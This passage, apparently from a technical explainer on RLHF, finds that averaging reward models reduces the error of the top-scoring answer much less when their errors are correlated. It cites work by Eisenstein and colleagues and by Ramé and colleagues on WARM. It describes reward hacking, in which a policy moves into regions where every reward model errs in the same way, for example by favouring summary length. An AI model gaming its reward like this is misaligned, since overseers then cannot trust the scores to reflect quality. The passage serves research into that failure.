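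Averaging reward models helps much less when they share errors. In the earlier example with 16 equally good answers, averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the average error of the top-scoring answer from 1.77 to 0.79. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 1.62. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves into regions far from the training data, where every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for WARM. If each of their reward models relied mainly on the length of a summary, the average would probably do so too. This is consistent with their formula, in which a feature that every run learns keeps its full influence.
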